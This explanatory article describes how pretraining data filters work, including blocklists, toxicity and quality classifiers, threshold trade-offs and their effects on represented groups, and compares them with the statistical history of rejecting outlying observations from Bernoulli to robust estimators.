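# What pretraining data filtering removes and why it matters for alignment

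## What is a pretraining filter, and how does it decide what to remove?

A pretraining filter is a rule or a model that selects text to delete from a language model's training data before training begins. Developers collect more data than anyone could read, mostly from the public web, and automatically delete a large part of it because it looks garbled, abusive or dangerous. Statistics has a similar, older practice, and people have argued since the eighteenth century about when an investigator may throw out an observation that does not fit the rest. Filtering has also become a question for AI safety because the remaining text is most of what a model learns from.

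Language models learn in two stages. The first and by far the larger is pretraining, in which the model processes a very large collection of text (the corpus) and adjusts its parameters to predict each next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers to instructions and training it to refuse some requests. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, attribute a model's general knowledge and capabilities to pretraining, and improvements in its ability to follow instructions to the later stage.

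A developer worried about toxic output can filter the pretraining data or address the problem in later training. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) reviewed what the big laboratories had disclosed about their data. OpenAI removed documents that broke its usage policies, including erotic content, before it trained GPT-4. Meta appears not to have filtered Llama 2's corpus for toxicity and to have left the problem to later training.

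### Why developers delete text

Most filtering aims to produce usable text and has little to do with harm. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies the bulk of many open corpora, yields about 20 terabytes of text a month. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) found that most of this text was menus, error messages, gibberish and duplicates rather than natural language. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports deleting nearly 90% of the documents in Common Crawl, including about half of the original documents because they were not in English.

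A second aim of filtering is to reduce toxicity, which in this field means insults, threats, slurs, obscenity and similar content. Developers hope that a model trained on little abusive text will produce little of it. According to Wang and colleagues, they usually filter for toxicity last, after filtering for quality and removing duplicates.

The third aim is to keep a model from learning dangerous things, such as the laboratory techniques needed to make a biological weapon. This requires a different kind of filter, because a dangerous virology paper may be well written, polite and scientifically sound, and a filter that looks for gibberish or swearing would miss it.

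### Counting rules and word lists

The crudest filters count simple features of a page, such as its words. When DeepMind 
filtered data for its Gopher model, it deleted a page if it had fewer than 50 words or more than 100,000, if its words averaged under 3 or over 10 characters, or if more than 90% of its lines began with a bullet point. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) explains that simple rules anyone can understand should leave less room for bias.

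Raffel and colleagues used similar rules to build C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, and dropped every page that contained a curly bracket, because these usually indicate computer code. They also dropped every page that contained any word on the public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". This last rule is a blocklist, a filter that flags text containing listed words, whatever the context.

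As Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) point out in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, the list's makers wanted to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed. The list includes "porn" and "sex", and a single occurrence of any listed word is enough to delete a page. It can therefore delete a clinic's page on sexual health as well as a pornographic one, and Dodge and colleagues found scientific, medical, legal and political pages among the deletions. The deletions also affected some groups of people more than others.

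Dodge and colleagues released C4 both with and without the blocklist applied. The blocklist cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, removing about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The deleted pages averaged around 1,400 tokens, against roughly 430 for the pages that stayed. One likely reason is that a single listed word is enough to remove a page, and long pages contain more words that could match.

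### Toxicity classifiers

A classifier filter uses a trained model instead of the list. The model gives each piece of text a score, and the developer deletes any text whose score is past a chosen threshold.

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) counted 29 research papers that used the service to filter pretraining data. It will shut down at the end of 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but the corpora and models that developers built with its scores will remain.

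The comments used to train Perspective came from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, according to *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of toxic output from language models. Between three and ten crowdsourced raters judged each comment, and its label was the share of them who called it toxic. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) gives the example of a comment that six out of ten raters found toxic, which got a label of 0.6. Jigsaw then trained Perspective to predict these labels from the text alone.

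Hartmann and colleagues find fault with nearly every step. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, but its instructions let raters apply the label when only one condition held. The model receives no information about who is speaking to whom, so a slur gets the same score whether it is used as an attack or among friends. The model also scores only the first 501 characters of each submission, an undocumented limit. This hardly matters for comments on news stories, but a developer who submitted a long web page in one piece would get a score for only its opening paragraph.

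Other developers have trained their own toxicity classifiers. Soldaini and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere, built two for Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, and made them small and fast enough to score billions of sentences. They trained both on forum comments published by Jigsaw, which carried tags such as "threat", "insult", "obscene" and "identity hate". One classifier detects obscene comments, and the other detects comments with at least one tag other than "obscene". *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building pretraining corpora, describes a classifier trained on 320,000 Jigsaw examples and intended to match Perspective. Its developers tested how closely its scores tracked Perspective's on 50,000 web documents. Much toxicity filtering therefore relies on classifiers trained on one company's labelled comments, which developers then apply to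 novels, court records and medical leaflets.

### Quality filters

Toxicity filters identify text to remove and keep everything else. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, contrast them with filters that identify text to keep and remove the rest. Most quality filters are of this second kind. The developer chooses a reference collection that seems good, trains a classifier to tell it apart from ordinary web pages, and keeps the web pages that the classifier cannot easily distinguish from the reference.

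OpenAI did this for GPT-3. As *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes, the positive examples were Wikipedia, a collection of books and WebText, a set of web pages selected partly by the votes of Reddit users; the negative examples were raw Common Crawl. Each page got a score *s* between 0 and 1. OpenAI did not apply a hard cut-off. It drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which yields mostly small values and now and then a large one, and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 − *s*. With the setting OpenAI chose (α = 9), the chance of keeping a page works out as

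(2 − *s*)⁻⁹.

The filter always keeps a page with a perfect score. It keeps a page scoring 0.9 about 42% of the time, a page scoring 0.5 less than 3% of the time, and a page scoring 0 about once in 512 times. OpenAI wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also some unlike the reference collection, and this random selection let a few of those in.

The Pile, an 800-gigabyte corpus from 22 sources, used the same method for its web portion. The appendix to *The Pile* (2021) lists how much text survives under each setting: 59% at α = 1, 24% at α = 3 and 6% at α = 9. The corpus was built with α = 3 because that setting left the required amount of text. Filter thresholds are commonly set this way, by how much data is needed rather than by where good writing ends and bad writing begins.

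Later developers have become more selective and more specific. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes running a quality classifier over one crawl of scientific and educational sites and keeping the top 2.83%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a pipeline that starts from 245 billion raw web pages and filters them differently by subject. It kept general English and science pages only if they passed a score threshold. It removed code pages only if they broke a rule and also scored badly, and it used no quality classifier for mathematics.

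### Whole sites, whole pages or single words

A filter's designers also have to choose how much text to remove at a time. The RefinedWeb developers blocked entire websites, using a list of 4.6 million domains. C4's blocklist removes whole pages, which is called document filtering. Soldaini and colleagues ran Dolma's toxicity classifiers on individual sentences and removed only those that scored too high.

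Token filtering removes or masks only the flagged words and leaves the rest of the page in the corpus. In one version, the flagged tokens stay in the model's context, but the training procedure ignores them when it scores the model's predictions, so the model isn't trained to produce them. Dolma handles personal information similarly. Its software replaces email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders if a web page contains five or fewer, and removes the whole page if it contains more.

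Deleting a whole page because of one bad paragraph also removes the good ones around it. Cutting only the bad words avoids this, but it requires a classifier that is accurate word by word, and the surrounding sentences may still reveal what was removed. How well this finer method works on dangerous knowledge is an empirical question.

### What the threshold does

*Precision* and *recall* measure how well a filter works. Precision is the share of removed text that was a target, and recall is the share of all target text that the filter removed. Over-removal is the removal of text the developer did not mean to catch. If a filter removes text that scores above a toxicity threshold, lowering the threshold removes more text, which raises recall and usually lowers precision.

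Longpre and colleagues measured how much text is at stake. They ran Perspective over a version of C4 that had not gone through the blocklist, and tried five thresholds:

| Delete pages scoring above | Share of C4 that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% |
| 0.9 | 95% |
| 0.7 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 76% |
| 0.3 | 61% |

Perspective's documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. Two developers could both follow this advice, yet one could delete 5% of the corpus and the other 39%.

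Soldaini and colleagues saw a similar spread with Dolma. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text, and a threshold of 0.0004 removed 29% to 35%. The second threshold is so low because most sentences score very close to 0 or 1, so moderate changes in the middle make little difference. The stricter setting generally gave better results on standard benchmarks, but they chose the lenient one because the strict one would have left them short of text.

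Some developers deliberately favour recall. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a website blocklist whose developers set its thresholds by hand. They favoured recall to reduce harmful behaviour in the finished models, and accepted that the list would include many harmless sites.

The share of removed documents that are harmless depends heavily on how rare the harmful ones are. Suppose 1% of a million documents are harmful, and a filter catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It removes 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful documents and 49,500 of the 990,000 harmless ones. Its recall is 90%, but its precision is about 15%, because about 85% of the 58,500 documents it removes are harmless.

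Whether this is a bad filter depends on what the developer cares about. It cuts the share of harmful documents in the corpus from 1% to about 0.1%, but it also removes 49,500 harmless documents, or 5% of the harmless text. Many developers would accept that loss because web text is plentiful. The loss is more serious if the harmless documents have something in common, such as being about medicine or coming from one community, because the model then loses much of one subject rather than a little of everything.

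Raising the threshold removes fewer harmless documents but misses more harmful ones. Suppose a higher threshold catches only 60% of the harmful documents but wrongly flags just 0.5% of the others. The filter now removes 6,000 harmful documents and 4,950 harmless ones, so precision rises to 55%. But 4,000 harmful documents stay in the corpus, up from 1,000. That may be fine if the filter targets swearing, but even a few remaining documents might matter a great deal if they explain how to build a weapon.

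The same arithmetic makes test results easy to misread. Developers often test a classifier on data that is half harmful and half harmless. On such a set, the first filter above would have a precision of about 95%. This is higher than its precision on the web only because harmless documents are far less common in the test set.

Perspective's scores have this problem. *RealToxicityPrompts* treated them as probabilities on the grounds that Jigsaw had calibrated the model. Hartmann and colleagues reply that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set that was half toxic, which resembles no real corpus. Both can be right, because a score calibrated on a balanced set can overstate the chance of toxicity where toxic pages are rare. If the scores were perfectly calibrated on the balanced set, a score of 0.9 would mean nine toxic comments for every harmless one. In a corpus with 99 harmless pages for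 each toxic one, the same score would mean odds of 9 to 99, or about an 8% chance that the page is toxic, assuming that toxic and harmless text each look much as they did in the balanced set.

Human checks of real filters are rare. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) had two linguistics students read 500 sentences from Common Crawl and say which they would remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of what four common filters had flagged. This figure doesn't estimate the filters' precision, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and only two students judged them. Still, some of the flags were clearly wrong, such as when Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about how people scrape rough skin off a wart to examine it.

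### What a score of "toxic" or "high quality" means

Longpre and colleagues say they have no ground truth. The labels "toxic" and "quality" in their study come from a classifier, and a human reader might disagree with them. Nearly every percentage in this literature has the same limitation. Soldaini and colleagues dislike the term "quality filter" because such filters select text by criteria they call "inherently ideological".

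The choice of toxicity detector makes a large practical difference. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) measured toxicity in C4 in two ways. A word list marked 0.01% of documents as toxic, while a classifier that counted a document as toxic if any one sentence was flagged marked 5.75%. The word list found little partly because C4's makers had already run one over the corpus. A detector's results can also change over time for the same text. Jigsaw retrained its Perspective classifier without announcing each new version, and Hartmann and colleagues recount that when researchers rescored the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%.

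Longpre and colleagues found that documents in C4 and the Pile with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than documents with low toxicity scores. When they sorted by quality instead, high- and low-quality documents differed little in profanity or sexual content. Books partly explain this in the Pile, where they scored well on quality because they were long and properly edited, but also contained far more swearing and sex than the other sources. C4 is a web crawl with no separate books section, so the explanation there is more speculative.

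A developer who filters for quality should therefore not expect to remove toxicity too, and may well concentrate it. Useful text can also get a low quality score. In the same study, biomedical papers, other academic writing and code all scored poorly, probably because they look so little like the reference collections. Soldaini and colleagues also found that their filters for quality, toxicity and duplicates rarely flagged the same text, so the total amount removed grew much faster than they had expected, which forced them to accept the lenient toxicity threshold.

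## When do statisticians think it right to discard an anomalous observation?

A developer who sets a filter's threshold decides how much good text to lose in order to remove the bad. Astronomers and surveyors have long faced a similar choice with measurements. If an astronomer measures the same angle ten times and nine results agree closely but the tenth is far from them, the tenth may be a recording error, or it may be a good measurement that differs by chance. Including a mistake in the average can ruin it, but discarding a good measurement also makes the average less accurate.

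Statisticians call an observation that lies far from the rest an outlier, and the right treatment depends on what caused it. *Rejection of Outliers* (Anscombe, 1960) gives the example of a researcher who measures the heights of people employed at a particular place. The results vary because people differ in height, because the researcher misreads the ruler or makes a mistake in arithmetic, and because he sometimes measures the wrong person, such as a visitor.

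If an outlier comes from a misreading or from a visitor, the researcher can drop it and forget it, because it contains no information about the employees. A very tall employee's height does contain such information. Anscombe thought it could still make sense to leave it out of some calculations, but only if the report mentioned the omission. However, the researcher usually can't tell which kind of outlier he has.

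### The astronomers' quarrel

In a 1777 memoir on observations that disagree, the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli questioned a common practice among astronomers of his day, who often discarded the readings that fitted worst and averaged the rest as if they were equally good. He saw no way to draw a line between readings to reject completely and readings to keep completely, and he pointed out that a rejected reading might have been the one that best corrected the others. He accepted rejection only when something had gone wrong during the observation and made the observer doubt the reading before comparing it with the rest.

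He had already worked out an alternative in a manuscript of 1769, which his nephew Jean Bernoulli summarised in an encyclopedia article, *Mean to take among observations*. The observer first estimates the largest error he could make, *r*, and draws a semicircle of that radius centred on the ordinary average. He weights each reading by the height of the semicircle above it, so readings farther from the centre count for less. A reading at distance *d* from the centre gets the weight √(*r*² − *d*²). The observer then calculates the weighted average, recentres the semicircle on it, and repeats until the average stops changing.

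In Bernoulli's example, *r* is 1,000 and the readings are 0, 900 and 1,200. The ordinary average is 700. The reading of 0 is furthest from that average, so it gets the least weight. This raises the next estimate to 750, and further rounds bring it to about 790. If *r* is 1,500, the weights differ less and the answer is only about 721. The method discards nothing, but its result depends on how honestly observers judge their own skill.

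Friedrich Bessel, the leading German astronomer of the next generation, was stricter. He wrote in 1838 that he had never rejected an observation merely because it lay far from the others, and had given every completed observation equal weight. He thought only a rule like this could keep arbitrary choices out of his results.

In 1852 Benjamin Peirce, a mathematician at Harvard, tried another way to remove the arbitrariness by publishing the first rejection rule based on probability. The rule takes the probability of getting all the observed errors if the observer keeps every reading. It compares this with the probability of the remaining errors if the observer discards the suspect readings, multiplied by the probability of making exactly that many abnormal observations. If the first figure is smaller, the observer discards the suspect readings. Peirce later ran the United States Coast Survey,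 whose clerks applied his rule routinely.

George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, attacked Peirce's rule in 1856, arguing that no calculation based purely on how much observations disagree could determine which of them to exclude. Edgeworth, in *On Discordant Observations* (1887), took Airy to mean that probability theory supplies no test at all and that an observer should use common sense and reject only huge errors. The American astronomer Joseph Winlock defended Peirce in the journal that had published Airy's attack. His reply considers Airy's objections in detail, according to *Miscellaneous Investigations 1851-1865*, an annotated bibliography of the period's work on probability.

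### Chauvenet's rule and what it costs

William Chauvenet, another American astronomer, reproduced Peirce's argument in a textbook of 1863 and then offered a simpler rule. It assumes that errors follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell-shaped curve. For a suspect reading, the observer works out the chance *p* that a single good reading would land at least that far from the mean. Among *n* good readings, he should expect *np* to be so extreme. If this is less than one half, he discards the reading. The condition for rejection is therefore

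*p* < 1/(2*n*).

For ten readings, the cut-off is a chance of 1 in 20, which corresponds to 1.96 standard deviations from the mean. The standard deviation measures spread, and about two thirds of normally distributed readings fall within one standard deviation of the mean.

The rule often discards good readings. Suppose the observer knows the true mean and standard deviation, and all ten readings are good. Each has a 95% chance of being kept, so the chance of keeping all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In the other 40% of samples, the rule discards at least one good reading. Taking more readings hardly helps, because the cut-off moves outwards but more readings could fall beyond it. For very large samples, the chance of discarding at least one good reading approaches 1 − *e*^(−1/2), or about 39%.

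In practice, observers estimate the mean and standard deviation from the same ten readings they are checking, so an extreme reading inflates the standard deviation used to judge it. This reduces the share of clean samples that lose a reading, but only to a little over a quarter.

The same inflation can keep bad readings from being discarded. Suppose six readings are 20, 21, 21, 22, 22 and 60. Their average is 27.7 and their standard deviation is 15.9, so the 60 lies 2.04 standard deviations from the average. Chauvenet's cut-off for six readings is 1.73, so his criterion rejects the 60. If one of the 22s were also 60, the average would rise to 34 and the standard deviation to 20.1. Each 60 would then lie only 1.29 standard deviations from the average, and the criterion would keep both. Statisticians call this masking. According to MathWorld, an online mathematics reference, Peirce's criterion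 is less vulnerable to masking than a rule that tests suspect readings one at a time, because it tests several together.

Edgeworth, an economist and statistician in London, criticised Chauvenet's rule for another reason. It sets a precise limit as if the mean and spread were known, but a small sample gives only rough estimates of them. In Chauvenet's example of 15 observations, the rule set a limit of 1.22 and rejected a value of 1.40. Edgeworth allowed for the uncertainty in the mean, which raised the limit to 1.30. When he also allowed for the uncertainty in the spread, the rejected value fell within the limit. He conceded in a footnote that one could also argue for estimating the mean and spread without the suspect value, which would lower the limit again.

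He also warned against picking out the most extreme value and then judging it as if it were chosen at random. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan had noticed that the digit 7 was unusually rare in the first 608 digits of π. For a digit chosen in advance, the odds against such a large deviation are about 45 to 1. But De Morgan noticed the 7 because its frequency was the most unusual of the ten digits, and the chance that at least one of the ten would deviate that much is about one in five.

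### What the cause has to do with it

Edgeworth thought much of the quarrel was unnecessary because the competing methods suited different kinds of error. He showed this with data he made from random digits. The sum of ten such digits averages 45 and can't exceed 100. One series was 45, 23, 31, 50, 42, 45, 136, and the only possible mistake was adding or subtracting 100. Airy's common sense is enough to tell that the 136 is certainly a mistake and that the 23 is certainly not, even though the odds against such a low sum are about 100 to 1.

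Another series ran 50, 54, 41, 73, 46, 38, 49, and here a mistake meant recording the sum or difference of two totals instead of a single total. The odds against an ordinary total as far out as 73 are about 250 to 1, but we can't tell from the numbers alone whether it is a mistake. The British astronomer E. J. Stone had proposed rejecting a reading in such cases if it is more likely to be a mistake than an ordinary error. Applying his rule requires an estimate of how common mistakes are.

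The decision depends heavily on the estimated blunder rate. Good readings land more than three standard deviations from the mean 27 times in 10,000. If blunders land there only once in 10,000 readings, then 27 of every 28 readings in that region are good, and an observer should keep them. If blunders land there once in a hundred readings, about four in five of the readings there are bad. The readings look the same in both cases, which supports Airy's claim that disagreement alone can't justify rejection. It doesn't support his wider scepticism about calculation, because observers who keep records can learn roughly how often they blunder.

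For his last series, Edgeworth averaged varying numbers of digits and multiplied each average by ten, which gave 31, 45, 43, 100, 43, 47.5 and 100. Each 100 came from a single digit, while the two 43s came from 36 and 100 digits. None of the values is a mistake, but some are much less precise than others, and their plain average is 58.5 when the true value is 45. The mathematician J. W. L. Glaisher had argued that an observer who knows a reading is less precise than the rest should still keep it, but give it less weight. A weighting method that Edgeworth adapted from Stone gave an estimate of 47.5.

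The median of this series, the middle value when the numbers are in order, is exactly 45. Edgeworth listed the median among the possible methods but left discussion of it for another paper.

He thought the choice also depended on what the observer wanted. Rejecting doubtful readings might make the result exactly right less often but prevent the worst errors. It may therefore suit an observer who cares most about avoiding a disaster, but not one who wants to be very close to the truth as often as possible.

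### Rejection as insurance

Anscombe quantified this trade-off. He complained that people had argued for a century about how often a rule should reject good readings without explaining why rules should be chosen by that rate. Statisticians of his day typically used rules that rejected about one good reading in 20*n*, and he wrote that "no one has explained why this should be so."

A chemist who routinely discards wild readings already believes that mistakes happen and wants to limit the damage. Anscombe compared a rule for discarding readings to fire insurance. The *premium* is the accuracy lost when all the readings are good, measured as the percentage increase in the variance (average squared error) of the final estimate. The *protection* is the reduction in squared error when some readings are bad. If the premium is small and the protection is good, the chemist can see that the rule is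 worth having without knowing the exact chance of a bad reading, just as a householder can judge a fire policy without knowing the exact chance of a fire.

Suppose the chemist takes four readings and knows from experience that their standard deviation is σ. She discards the reading furthest from their average if it is more than 2.80σ away. On clean data, she loses about one reading in 800, and Anscombe calculated that the variance of her average rises by 2%, which she accepts in exchange for protection against bad readings.

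Now suppose that one of the four readings contains an extra error of 10σ. If she keeps it, the average squared error of her result is 26 times what it would be with clean data. The rule is almost certain to remove an error this large, and averaging the other three readings gives a squared error only 1.33 times the clean value. The rule therefore reduces her average squared error overall if more than about one set of readings in 1,200 contains such an error.

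The rule protects much less against moderate errors. It keeps an observation with an extra error of about 3.7σ roughly half the time, although that error would multiply the squared error by about 4.5. A rule of this sort therefore works best when mistakes are large and rare, like Edgeworth's stray hundreds.

Chauvenet's rule loses more precision when all the readings are good. For ten readings with a known standard deviation, Anscombe's approximate formula shows the rule increasing the variance of the estimated mean by about 26%. His analysis favoured the 1884 proposal of another American, T. W. Wright, that anyone who hadn't made the observations should reject a reading only if it lay more than 3.37 standard deviations from the mean. Wright's rule discards about one good reading in a thousand, however large the sample is.

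If the chemist has only three readings and doesn't know their true spread, she gets little protection for a 2% premium. She can discard an extreme reading only when it is at least 82 times as far from the middle reading as the other one is. Anscombe called this "utterly useless and absurd".

### Keeping the reading and limiting its pull

In 1960 the statistician John Tukey showed how badly some standard methods performed when the data departed only slightly from a normal distribution. He studied contamination, in which most readings come from one source and a few come from another, more variable one. His work helped start robust statistics, the study of methods that work nearly as well as the usual ones on clean data and much better on contaminated data.

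A single reading can shift the ordinary average by any amount if it is extreme enough. The average *m* is the value that makes the differences *x* − *m* sum to zero, so each reading pulls on it in proportion to its distance from *m*.

The median depends on whether each reading is above or below the middle, not on how far away it is. Changing a 60 to a 6,000 has no effect if 60 is already above the median. More than half of the readings would have to be bad before they could move the median arbitrarily far.

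The Swiss statistician Peter Huber proposed a compromise in 1964. In his estimator, a reading's pull grows with distance up to a limit *k* and then stays constant:

pull = *x* − *m* if the reading is within *k* of *m*, and +*k* or −*k* if it is further away.

The estimate is the value of *m* at which these limited pulls balance. Readings near the centre count as they do in an ordinary average. Distant readings still count, but none pulls harder than a reading at distance *k*.

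For the six readings in the masking example, with *k* set to 2, the methods give these results:

| Method | One reading of 60 | Two readings of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Average after Chauvenet's rule | 21.2 | 34.0 |
| Median | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Huber's estimator | 21.6 | 22.0 |

Chauvenet's rule works well with one wild reading and fails completely with two. The median and Huber's estimator barely change. They don't require anyone to decide whether the 60s are mistakes, and they avoid the sudden jump when a reading crosses a rejection threshold.

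Anscombe's terms apply to these methods too. In large, clean, normally distributed samples, the median has a steep premium, with a variance 57% higher than the ordinary average's. The premium for Huber's estimator with *k* at 1.5 standard deviations is only about 4%. If one reading in ten instead comes from a source with three times the spread, the variance of the ordinary average rises by 80%, and the median does no better. Huber's estimator does much better than either, with a variance about 30% above that of the ordinary average in clean data.

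Robust methods can give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Anscombe noted that in a study of a farm's or factory's output, the quantity that matters is usually the mean yield. A few enormous harvests raise that mean, so a median that ignores their size would understate what the farm produces, even though every measurement was correct.

### When the outliers were the discovery

The Antarctic ozone hole is the usual example of the danger of rejecting anomalous data automatically. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen from about 300 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone, to about 200. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone over the same region since 1978. According to the popular story, NASA's software had discarded the low readings as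 errors, and nobody at NASA saw the hole until they rechecked the raw data in response to the British paper.

Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters, who worked on the satellite's ozone data at NASA, have given a different account. The software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units as suspect but kept them. In 1984 the team noticed many flagged readings from October 1983, all clustered over Antarctica. They compared these with reports from the South Pole ground station, which showed nearly normal values. The station's values later proved wrong, but at the time they were a good reason to suspect the satellite. The team had already submitted a summary of its findings for an August 1985 conference when the British paper appeared.

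This account comes from people with a stake in how others remember the episode. But the readings can't have been lost, as they were in the strong version of the popular story, because NASA scientists published maps of the ozone hole in 1986 using the satellite's data from earlier years. The rejection rule delayed the discovery by labelling accurate readings as doubtful, and a faulty check on the ground then made the label seem justified.

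The location of the flagged readings was a strong clue that they weren't random instrument faults. Anscombe's calculations assume that whatever spoils one observation doesn't affect its neighbours. Faults of that kind would have scattered suspect readings around the globe, but these came from one region in one season. Counting rejected readings without checking where they came from would miss such a pattern. A robust average would also have missed the ozone hole, because the affected region was such a small part of the planet that the global median would have barely moved.

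### Where statisticians stand now

Some statisticians and scientists still hold roughly Bernoulli's position, that only a known cause, such as a broken instrument or a contaminated sample, justifies rejecting an observation. This protects real but surprising observations. But the cause of a blunder is often impossible to find afterwards, and Anscombe pointed out that one sufficiently bad reading can ruin an analysis no matter how many good ones there are. He also noticed that even writers who condemned all rejection tended to make an exception for obviously incorrect readings. The rule can also introduce bias if researchers look for faults only in inconvenient readings, because they will miss faults in the rest.

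Judgement can sometimes identify a mistake when a formula can't. Anscombe gave an example with nine crop yields, eight of them between 4.9 and 6.4 and one of 13.9. Because of the experiment's layout, three of the readings, including the 13.9, fitted equally badly, so a rule based only on the size of the misfit couldn't choose among them. An experimenter would probably guess that someone had written 13.9 for 3.9. Cockayne (1962), in *Treatment of Outlying Observations*, quotes an earlier statistician, Paul Rider, who thought the whole question was a matter of common sense and the judgement of experienced observers.

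Others reject by rule, especially when they have too much data to inspect by hand. Branham (2017), in *Techniques for dealing with discordant observations*, writes that astronomers who find discordant data almost invariably reject them. A fixed rule treats every reading alike, and its users can calculate in advance how much they will lose by it in the long run. *Robust Chauvenet Outlier Rejection* (2018) fixes some of the faults in Chauvenet's older procedure by replacing its easily distorted parts with more robust ones. The robust parts cope with more and worse contamination but give less precise results, so the new procedure uses them first to remove the worst readings and then switches to more precise methods.

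The remaining position is to keep every reading and limit its influence. The Analytical Methods Committee of the Royal Society of Chemistry (1989) recommended this approach to chemists in *Robust Statistics: How Not to Reject Outliers*. It avoids an all-or-nothing decision about each reading, but someone still has to choose how quickly a reading's weight falls with its distance from the rest.

All of these positions developed mainly around estimating a quantity such as an angle, a concentration or an average yield. Anscombe explicitly excluded from his argument observations made to study how much a population varies, so anyone who applies it elsewhere, including to training text, has to ask what the data are for.

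## Does the case for discarding outliers carry over to training text?

An astronomer who measures an angle ten times wants one number, and an extreme reading might pull that number away from the truth. A language model has to estimate how likely each next token is in every kind of text, including rare kinds. Since the goal isn't to estimate what a typical web page looks like, a page in Faroese or a paper on an obscure parasite isn't a bad measurement.

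Training is therefore closer to the case Anscombe set aside, in which the observations are used to measure how much a population varies. Limiting the influence of extreme observations makes sense when the goal is to estimate a central value, but a language model also has to learn the extremes.

### How a filter changes what the model learns

Suppose text *x* makes up a share *p*(*x*) of the corpus and a filter removes it with probability *r*(*x*). The model then learns from

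*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)(1 − *r*(*x*)) / (1 − *R*),

where *R* is the share of the whole corpus that the filter removes. Dividing by 1 − *R* makes the new shares sum to one. If the filter removes the same fraction of everything, the two terms cancel and the model simply gets less text. The mixture changes only when the filter removes some kinds of text at a higher rate than others.

Suppose one group of people wrote 1% of a corpus of a million documents, and a filter removes 40% of that group's documents and 10% of everyone else's. The group keeps 6,000 of its 10,000 documents, and the others keep 891,000 of their 990,000. The group's share of the corpus falls by about a third, from 1% to about 0.67%.

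A group's average removal rate can hide a larger change within the group. If half of the group's documents are in dialect, and the filter removes 70% of those but only 10% of the rest, the average is still 40%. But dialect drops from half of the group's text to a quarter, and its share of the corpus falls by two thirds. The model then learns from text that makes the group's writing look more like everyone else's than it is.

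More data doesn't fix this. When Chauvenet's rule discards good readings, it usually takes them about equally from both sides of the mean. The average becomes less precise but stays centred on the right value, and more readings restore the precision. But a filter that removes 40% of one group's text and 10% of everyone else's leaves that group with the same 0.67% share whether it is applied to a million documents or a billion.

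A developer who knew the removal rate *r* for each kind of document could correct for it by weighting the surviving documents in proportion to 1/(1 − *r*). This works only if some documents of each kind survive, as they did with GPT-3's random selection, which kept some pages at every score. A hard threshold removes every document below it, so none are left to reweight.

Changing the mixture of training text isn't an error in itself. The raw web contains a great deal of advertising and spam, and a developer may reasonably want a model that writes more like an encyclopedia. But a mixture the developer chose is different from one that came about because a classifier scored a dialect badly, and the formula applies equally to both.

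### Garbled, planted and rare text

Odd text in a corpus has at least three causes, and the statisticians' arguments apply differently to each.

Some text is garbled, often because software failed to extract it properly from a web page. Garbled text is the closest equivalent to a measurement error, so a developer can justifiably discard it. Removing duplicates is also justified, although they aren't really outliers. A dataset with a hundred copies of a page counts one observation a hundred times, and deleting 99 copies corrects the page's share of the data.

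Garbled text may do less damage to a model than an outlier does to an average. A large model can learn to predict gibberish when the preceding text is gibberish, with little effect on its other predictions. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They trained models of different sizes on the raw text and on each filtered version, going over the same text many times, and measured how well the models predicted three cleaner collections of text. At 15 million parameters, the model trained on raw text showed no sign of ever outperforming those trained on four of the filtered versions. At 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the raw text eventually did better than those trained on any of the five.

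They also deliberately mixed in twice as much text with its words in random order, and the 330-million-parameter model ended up better than without it. Their explanation is that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" in it.

Developers still have reason to filter. Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered training on a full 240-trillion-token crawl would start to outperform filtered training at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far. Below that scale, filtering out junk saves computing power. They also measured only prediction and benchmark scores, not whether the models were abusive or dangerous.

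They expect more harm from fluent falsehoods, such as many pages stating that the capital of France is Copenhagen. An astronomer can ignore a mistaken measurement that happens to fall near the right value, but a false sentence can differ from a true one by a single word and still teach the wrong fact. A filter for unusual text has no basis for removing it. In a small check on four subjects, they used a language model to judge web pages related to exam questions, and pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one.

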